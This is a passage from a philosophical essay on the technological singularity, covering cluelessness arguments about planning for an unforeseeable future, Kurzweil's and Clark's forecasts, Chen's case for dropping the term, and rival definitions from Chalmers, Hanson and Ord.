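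People could try to prevent such a race without knowing anything about superhuman minds. A treaty might save money and avoid an ordinary war before the singularity happens. Similarly, a tenant whose house will be demolished in June can have good reason to fix the heating the November before.

But most people who want to prevent the race want humanity to survive it. That hope concerns the later period, and under (a) they have no grounds for thinking a treaty would help. Acting only on the approach is consistent, but it leaves out people's main reason for worrying about a singularity.

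### Keeping options open

Another suggestion is that people who can't foresee the future should avoid irreversible actions, so that they can decide later, when they know more. Clark similarly says it would likely be good to slow the development of AI, if people could do so elegantly, to have longer to deal with its implications.

Whether keeping options open requires foresight depends on when people expect to use them. Suppose a government has to choose between two policies, one worth 100 and the other worth nothing, and has no idea which is which. If it chooses now, it gets 50 on average. If it waits, it loses 10, so it ends up with 90 if it finds out which policy is better and 40 on average if it finds out nothing. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the government has a good enough chance of learning something useful and will still be able to act on it.

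If it expects to learn and decide before the singularity, that is no problem for (a). If it is keeping options open for people to use afterwards, it is predicting that there will be people then, that they will know more, and that the machines will let them choose.

People also need foresight to decide which options matter, because every choice closes some. A man who never marries, to keep his options open, gives up the option of a fifty-year marriage. A country that delays building a superintelligence keeps the option of never building one, but some of its citizens will die of diseases that the machine might have cured. Keeping options open requires less foresight than making a detailed plan, but it is still incompatible with (a) if the options are for use after the singularity.

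### Cluelessness

A defender of (a) might reply that people make plans even though they never know the long-run effects of what they do. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used this kind of ignorance to argue against consequentialism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences. According to MIT's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, he argues that many acts affect which people will exist, and so have massive effects that nobody can trace. If consequentialism were true, it would then be almost impossible to tell whether Hitler acted wrongly. Since it is easy to tell, he concludes that consequentialism is false.

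In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves shows that even a small act can have such effects. If she helps an old lady across the road, both get home slightly later and delay other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds can determine which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is then born, who lives a different life and has different descendants.

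These effects probably don't all cancel out. Greaves compares them to a random walk. If a gambler wins or loses a pound on each toss of a coin, after 100 tosses he is on average about £8 away from where he started, and after 10,000 tosses about £80. The gap tends to grow, but nobody can predict in which direction. So nobody can know whether helping the old lady will turn out for the best.

Greaves thinks this needn't stop anybody from helping her. For every story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping does. The two possibilities therefore make no difference to the expected value of helping, which is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by how likely they are. That leaves the foreseeable effects, which favour helping.

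Lenman objects that this relies on a principle of indifference, by which people should give possibilities equal probabilities when they have no reason to think one more likely than another. The principle can give contradictory answers. If someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and we know nothing about the books, we might give "red" a probability of one half, because the book is either red or not. But if we list ten possible colours, we get one tenth. Greaves replies that this only shows that the principle needs restricting, and that it clearly works in the case of the old lady. In *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), Elinor Mason argues that people can't reason about what to do without it.

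Lenman also thought that the foreseeable good would be a drop in the ocean. In a reply also called *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell answers that what matters is "the size of the drop, not the size of the ocean". Saving a life is just as important when much larger things are also at stake.

If Greaves and Chappell are right, a person who believes (a) can carry on with ordinary life, such as helping old ladies and saving for a holiday, without counting the unknown effects after the singularity for or against what he does. But this gives him no reason to try to steer the singularity, so Bostrom's objection still stands.

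### When there are reasons on both sides

Greaves thinks some cases are harder. In what she calls complex cluelessness, people have some reasons to think one act's unforeseen effects will tend to be better than another's, other reasons to think they will tend to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Her example is giving money for bed nets that protect children from malaria. Saving children's lives probably affects population size, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments don't mirror each other as the stories about the dictator do, so they don't simply cancel out.

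It is often unclear whether an effort to influence a singularity would help or harm. Research on making AI safe might prevent a disaster, or it might reassure companies that would otherwise have slowed down. One careful person might estimate that a project raises the chance of a good outcome by two percentage points, and another that it lowers the chance by one. Greaves tentatively raises the possibility that a rational person in this position should have a set of probabilities rather than a single one, and that there may then be no fact about whether that person is permitted to go ahead. She also notes that choosing a job or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and most people make these decisions without being paralysed.

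*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) disputes her distinction between simple and complex cases, and concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. Even so, cluelessness would be a problem for planning in general, with the singularity as only one example.

In any case, complex cluelessness doesn't support (a), because it arises when people have too many reasons to expect particular effects, whereas (a) implies that they have none. Two advisers who disagree about whether safety research will backfire have both already rejected (a).

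### Hope and welcome

People can care about what they can't foresee. Chappell imagines a magic box that, if opened, will either cause a future holocaust or prevent one, and nobody has any clue which. Its owner has no reason to open it or to leave it shut, but he should still care enormously about what it does. Likewise, someone who believes (a) can hope that the singularity goes well and worry that it won't.

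Anyone can hope that the singularity will be good, but welcoming it requires some evidence that it will be. In 1998 Yudkowsky answered the question of what life will be like after the singularity with "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question, but he answered "Yes" to whether the singularity is a good thing.

These answers can both be right. A diner can recommend a restaurant without knowing tonight's menu, because he knows that the cook is good. Yudkowsky similarly thought superintelligent beings would be better than people at working out what is good, more likely to be influenced by it, and better able to bring it about. But that is a prediction about what such beings would want, so he could not have combined it with (a). The prediction is also doubtful, and Yudkowsky later became one of the best-known people warning that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone, a warning that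 also requires foresight.

### Kurzweil's life after 2045

Kurzweil is a good test case for whether someone can plan for a future he calls hard to see. In *Kurzweil, Ray*, an interview on the website of the management writer Tom Peters, he called the singularity an event so transformative that "it's difficult to see beyond it". He then said that tiny robots in people's brains would replace the signals from their senses with signals from a virtual world, where they could visit a Mediterranean beach or have a different body. In *Reinventing humanity* he wrote that people will think and create "in ways we can scarcely even contemplate today". But he also expects them to be funnier, sexier and better at music, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a chapter critical of him.

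He doesn't contradict himself, because "difficult" and "scarcely" don't mean "impossible". Many of his details are also about the years before 2045, his date for the singularity. He expected virtual reality inside the nervous system by the late 2020s, and the chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* on the effects of such technology includes scenarios for 2010 and 2030.

His claim about music is harder to defend. He can predict better music without knowing how it will sound, just as a person can predict a cure without describing it, but he needs a standard for "better". Kurzweil says that people will have more of "all the things that we value in humans", which assumes that today's values will still be the right measure. Yet he also says that the singularity will transform the concepts people use to give their lives meaning. He could hold both views, but he would need to explain why the singularity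 will transform people's idea of death and leave their sense of humour intact.

His practical advice, however, is easy to reconcile with his uncertainty. He told the interviewer that people can be highly confident that life-extending technologies are coming, and that knowing this "can affect our behavior today". He advised them to look after their health now so that they are in good shape when the technologies arrive. This advice concerns the period before a singularity, and most of it would be sensible even if no singularity came.

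His high confidence is less sensible. He cited torcetrapib, a heart drug that Pfizer was spending a record billion dollars to test, as an example of progress against ageing. Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006 because patients taking the drug were dying at a higher rate than those who weren't. *Machines of Loving Grace* adds that in 2009 he expected technology to give him the body of a forty-year-old by 2024, which doesn't seem to have happened. Such mistakes don't make a person inconsistent, but they are a reason to prefer plans that don't depend on the forecast being right.

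Clark's lecture raises the same question of consistency. He said that if AI systems start to design their own successors, which he expects by December 2028, anything he might predict "would sound truly crazy". He then made several predictions, including a machine economy that separates from the human one, and urged his audience to choose what kind of world to build. These statements are consistent, because a prediction can sound crazy and still have good grounds. But he also imagined a world where what used to take ten years takes one. If a parliament in that world took two years to pass a law, twenty years' worth of change at today's pace would happen before the law passed. If Clark is right about the speed, people will have to make most of their choices beforehand, while they can still foresee some of the effects.

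## Whether to keep, redefine or drop the term

Vinge kept using the word "singularity" after admitting that it was misleading. The philosopher M. Chen thinks people should drop the word and give up the concept instead of repairing it. He defends this view, called eliminativism about the singularity, in *A Trilemma for the Singularitarian* (*Philosophy & Technology*, 2023).

By "singularitarians" Chen means people who believe that a singularity will probably happen soon, and that people should act now to make it beneficial or at least harmless. His argument goes like this:

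1. The concept of a technological singularity has a literal sense, a metaphorical sense, or no sense at all.
2. If it has a literal sense, a singularity is a mathematical artefact, which turns up in theories but probably never in nature.
3. If it has a metaphorical sense, the data don't show that singularitarians are right, because a rival hypothesis fits them equally well.
4. If it has no sense, what singularitarians say is meaningless.
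5. So a singularity is a mathematical artefact, or the data fail to support belief in one, or talk of it is meaningless.

Chen concludes that people should drop the concept, but step 5 supports this only if the concept is meaningless. Astronomers don't have enough data to say whether anything lives on Jupiter's moon Europa, but they still need the concept of life on Europa to say what they are looking for.

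### The literal and metaphorical readings

Chen's literal sense of "singularity" is the mathematical one, in which a quantity becomes infinite. He is probably right that this never happens in nature, but that would make a forecast of it false rather than incoherent.

He accuses Chalmers of inconsistency for accepting that physics would stop the speed explosion short of infinity while still thinking it important. But coming close is often enough. For example, a vacuum flask keeps tea hot even though its vacuum is imperfect.

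Step 1 is also questionable. The word "mouse" now has a second literal sense, so someone who asks a shop for a wireless mouse isn't speaking metaphorically. "Singularity" could acquire one too if people defined it clearly. Chen counts all such uses as metaphorical, so step 3 has to be true of every one of them.

His case for step 3 is mainly a reply to one argument for a singularity, the Argument from Acceleration. Its defenders say that technological progress has long been accelerating and will probably do so for several more decades, and that this would radically transform people's bodies, minds and societies. They support it with charts of exponential growth in computing. Following Modis, Chen replies that natural growth follows an S-curve, which starts out like an exponential but levels off at a ceiling. Here are two quantities that both start at 1 and at first double every year:

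| Years | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of one million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 512,000 |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | about 999,000 |

Chen is right that the first ten years of data don't settle the matter, since nobody could tell from those data alone which curve they belong to. But this is an objection to the evidence for a singularity, and a claim has to mean something before evidence can fail to support it.

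An S-curve also prevents a singularity only if its ceiling is low. If the best human minds score 1,000 on the scale in the table, machines would pass them in about the tenth year on either curve. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes much the same point about growth that looks hyperbolic. A model that fits badly near the ceiling can still be a good guide to a very large rise in capability before it.

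Some kinds of singularity don't need acceleration. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg 2009) describes a "linear takeover", in which human intelligence stays constant while machines improve by the same amount every year and eventually overtake people. Sandberg also lists Modis among those who define the singularity as the middle of an S-curve, where progress stops speeding up and starts to slow down. Under that definition, data that fit an S-curve would be evidence for a singularity.

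Chen adds the "slowdown hypothesis" of Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti. It holds that AI researchers keep discovering further mental processes that an intelligent machine would need, and that each requires its own research, so progress should slow down and may already be declining. The worry was reasonable when they published it in 2012, but it looks much weaker now. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported OpenAI's claim that one of its models had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

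### Whether the concept is nonsense

Step 4 is true, since a sentence that depends on a meaningless word is itself meaningless. But it doesn't establish that "singularity" is meaningless. Chen suspects that it is, mainly because the concept is obscure. He says that it has no precise, universally accepted definition, and that people tend to define it using other obscure terms, such as "superhumanity". He also mentions critics who call the subject baloney, and a character in a Ken MacLeod novel who calls it the "rapture of the nerds".

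The jokes don't show that the term is meaningless, because a term can be obscure and still mean something. Biologists have proposed more than twenty definitions of "species" and still disagree about them, but "Passenger pigeons are an extinct species" is true under all of them.

Chen accepts that machines with superhuman intelligence may come, and that people can plan for the effects of advanced AI without the concept of a singularity. Singularitarians could therefore restate their view as "Machines far more intelligent than people will probably exist soon, and we should act now to make that go well." If they meant this all along, the word "singularity" was unnecessary but not nonsensical.

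That "singularity" is unnecessary would be a better reason to drop it than that it is self-contradictory. Doctors once used "consumption" for several diseases that made people waste away. The diseases were real, but doctors dropped the word once they could tell them apart. If "singularity" similarly lumps together claims that need different evidence, people who care about the evidence might do better without it.

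Chen also calls the search for the right definition a needless distraction from real-world problems. Ugar (2025), in *On the "bullshit" of the intelligent explosion and singularity discourse*, complains that talk of a singularity draws ethicists away from present harms, such as algorithmic discrimination. However, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defends discussing a singularity even if it is very unlikely, because so much would be at stake. Renaming the singularity wouldn't settle this dispute about how to spend time, since Ugar objects to talk of an intelligence explosion too.

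Other philosophers doubt that a singularity will happen without calling the idea meaningless. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, defines the hypothesis as the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that it depends on assumptions about growth that have too little support. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to recent criticism by academic philosophers, also assumes that the hypothesis makes sense. It concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but defends the more modest claim that self-improvement could soon change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety.

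### Separating the claims

People who want to keep the concept have tried to repair it in several ways. The simplest is to stop treating different claims as one. In his 2007 essay on the three schools of thought about the singularity, Yudkowsky gave each school a core claim and a strong claim, roughly as follows:

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technology feeds on itself, so people who expect as much change as they have already seen expect too little | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive |
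| Event Horizon | Minds better than human ones will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict that future at all |
| Intelligence Explosion | Better minds can make still better minds | Each improvement sets off more than one other, and superintelligence soon follows |

A person can accept all three core claims at once, but the strong claims conflict, as Kurzweil's trends do with Vinge's wall.

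Yudkowsky complained that people mash the schools together into "Singularity paste". Keeping them apart protects forecasters from accidentally contradicting themselves, but it doesn't make the strong Event Horizon claim any easier to defend. It also means no longer treating the singularity as a single idea that a person can believe in or reject.

Yudkowsky also wanted each school to have premises and a conclusion. He rejected defining the singularity as the time of fastest progress because that definition gives no reason why that time would be important. His requirement is useful because a definition can be consistent but not worth using.

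Sandberg divided the idea further, into nine meanings: accelerating change, technology that improves itself, an intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence, a prediction horizon, a shift to a new form of organisation, a crisis brought on by growing complexity, the middle of an S-curve, and infinite progress. The charge that forecasters undermine themselves applies mainly to the prediction horizon. The charge that nothing in history can become infinite applies to infinite progress, which he thought few people, if any, considered plausible. (He suggested one possible exception, the physicist Frank Tipler, who proposed that a collapsing universe would end in a state of infinite information.)

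Sandberg worried that people who associate the word with mathematics dismiss all nine meanings as physically impossible. His list helps prevent this, but it doesn't show which meaning to adopt.

### Choosing one claim

Chalmers did choose. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), he distinguished a loose sense of the word, in which ever faster change has unpredictable consequences, from a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He adopted a moderate sense between them, Good's intelligence explosion, and restated the argument for it:

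1. There will be machines at least as intelligent as an average person, before long.
2. If there are, there will be machines more intelligent than any person, soon after.
3. If there are, there will be machines as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse, soon after.
4. So there will be machines of this last kind, before too long.

Chalmers attached the words "absent defeaters" to every step of his argument. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build the machines. He was careful not to define a defeater as anything that would prevent a singularity. Otherwise his conclusion would have been that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it, which is true of every event.

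The argument avoids both main charges because it involves no infinity and no claim that the future is unforeseeable. It also avoids Chen's objection about S-curves because it doesn't require exponential growth, and Chalmers thought hardware trends were a poor guide to when such machines would arrive, since finding the right software was the harder problem.

Chalmers's definition assumes that people can compare the intelligence of different systems. He acknowledged this and planned to restate his argument without that assumption. His definition also leaves out the difficulty of seeing past the singularity, which Vinge thought was its distinctive feature. Chalmers kept the name because he thought the process would be similar enough to a mathematical singularity to make it "not altogether inappropriate". This is a modest defence of the term, especially when "intelligence explosion" was already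 available.

### Hanson's several singularities

Ten years after the symposium, Hanson redefined "singularity" in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008) as "an overwhelming departure from prior trends", with uneven and very rapid change afterwards. He used economic growth to identify such departures. The hunter-gatherer population doubled about every 250,000 years. After some people took up farming, the farming population doubled about every 900 years. Since the Industrial Revolution, world output has come to double about every 15 years.

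Hanson therefore counted farming and industry as two earlier singularities, and tentatively suggested two more, in the growth of animal brains and of the universe. Each change sped up growth by a factor of 60 to 250. Another change of this size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. (Hanson wrote "from a week to a month", which is faster than his own figures imply.) But two well-documented cases are a small sample, and he warned against confidently expecting the pattern to continue.

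This definition answers the charge about infinity, because each era settles into steady exponential growth, which stays finite at every date. It also makes forecasting legitimate, and Hanson made many forecasts. He expected the next era to start with machines that could do most mental work as well as people, and he thought these would most likely come from copying human brains into computers. Wages might then fall below what most people could live on, while landlords and owners of machine-making businesses grew rich very quickly.

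Hanson's definition, which is very different from Vinge's, no longer requires a singularity to be unique or to involve superhuman minds. Under this definition, singularities have happened before, and machines no cleverer than people could bring about the next one.

Chen compares this redefinition to one in *Through the Looking-Glass*, where Humpty Dumpty tells Alice that "glory" means "a nice knock-down argument", because words mean whatever he chooses. But Alice is confused because he uses the word first and explains it only when she asks. Hanson defines his word when he introduces it, and readers can check his examples against growth figures. Physicists have similarly redefined "work", so that a man who holds up a heavy suitcase without moving it does no work on it, however tired he gets.

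Chen has a better point when he asks why Hanson needs the word "singularity." His suggested alternatives include "paradigm shift," which isn't an obvious improvement because people now apply it to minor changes as well as scientific revolutions. But a plain phrase such as "jump in the growth rate" would describe what Hanson is measuring without suggesting a connection to black holes.

### Other names

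In 1998, McCluskey suggested calling the singularity "the transcendence", the name Vinge liked, or "the transcension". He thought the idea was useful because it jolted people out of expecting change to continue at a steady pace, but he worried that the mathematical term "singularity" encouraged people with apocalyptic tendencies to expect an instantaneous jump.

*We need a better word than "Singularity"*, a blog post by a publisher of one of Vinge's novels, similarly argues that the mathematical word is misleading. The post describes 1/x as increasing "exponentially" towards infinity near zero, but the growth is hyperbolic. If someone explaining the problem with the word can confuse the two kinds of growth, other readers probably will too.

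Grout (2018), in *The Singularity Isn't Simple! (However We Look at It)*, doubts that "singularity" is the right word, because people may be confusing uncertainty with discontinuity. He points out that if the singularity happened overnight, we would most likely still wake up the next morning. The world might be very different and hard to predict, but history would still be continuous.

Vinge preferred "singularity" to "horizon" for reasons unrelated to infinity, which he explained in a message that Hanson posted on 19 September 1998. He wrote that people had crossed technological horizons before and that their minds had been flexible enough to cope. "Horizon" also suggests that the same people who approach it will come out on the other side. He compared the change to a fertilised egg growing into a child. Someone could call the child an enhanced embryo, but that would be an odd way to describe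 so large a change. He conceded that "horizon" would be the better word for people who became superhuman themselves.

A new name can fix a misleading term but not a contradictory claim. Saying that nobody can foresee anything beyond "the transcendence", and also that it will cure every disease, is as contradictory as saying the same about "the singularity". Sometimes a new name also reflects a different forecast. Max More told the 1998 symposium that he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", because he thought that even a superintelligence would have to work at the pace of slower people and organisations.

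### The word in 2025 and 2026

Ord reserves "singularity" for a point where the curve in a mathematical model becomes vertical, and says that futurists often use the word with "an almost mystical undertone". He uses "recursive self-improvement" for AI helping to build better AI, and "intelligence explosion" for a rapid escalation of this process.

This lets him distinguish an explosion from a singularity, which the older usage obscures. Suppose an AI system's capability, A, grows at the rate A × log A, where log is the natural logarithm. If A starts at 2, it reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. A grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite, so this is an explosion without a singularity. Ord also shows that growth can reach a singularity only if the time needed to produce each new generation of AI shrinks rapidly towards zero.

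*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It uses "intelligence explosion" for a speed-up that fits years of AI progress into months, and "singularity" for the date on which the formula for that speed-up goes to infinity.

"Intelligence explosion" also allows finer distinctions. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes one type in which AI improves only software, a second in which it also improves chip technology, and a third in which it improves chip production as well. These differences matter to forecasters because training a new model takes much less time than building a chip factory.

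The substitute terms also have problems. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" even when people still do nearly all the work and the gains soon taper off. For Axios, the "full" version requires AI to build ever better successors with minimal human guidance. Replacing "singularity" with this phrase would therefore leave it just as unclear whether the process has already begun. Ord adds that some recent models of an "intelligence explosion" actually describe AI becoming cheaper to run, which he would call an efficiency explosion.

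Company leaders often prefer the word "singularity". Altman, Musk and Hassabis have all used it, but Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers "the AI exponential", according to Axios. His phrase doesn't suggest infinity or a wall, but an exponential curve has no special points, so the phrase can't name an event. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) treats the event horizon as a metaphor for the moment when people build a system that can improve itself without them.

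Philosophers still use "singularity" too, as in Harillo Pla's *Technological Singularity* (2026). These examples can't show which usage is more common, but they do show that writers haven't settled on a single meaning. An article on the University of Sydney's website, replying to Altman, says that the term "has a precise meaning". It credits Vinge with a definition in which machines surpass people, begin to improve themselves, and set off a change too fast for people to predict or control. That definition combines all three of Yudkowsky's schools and differs from the one Vinge gave in 1993.

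Readers therefore have to check which sense an author has in mind. "There will be an intelligence explosion but no singularity" is a sensible forecast as Ord uses the terms, but a contradiction as Chalmers uses them.
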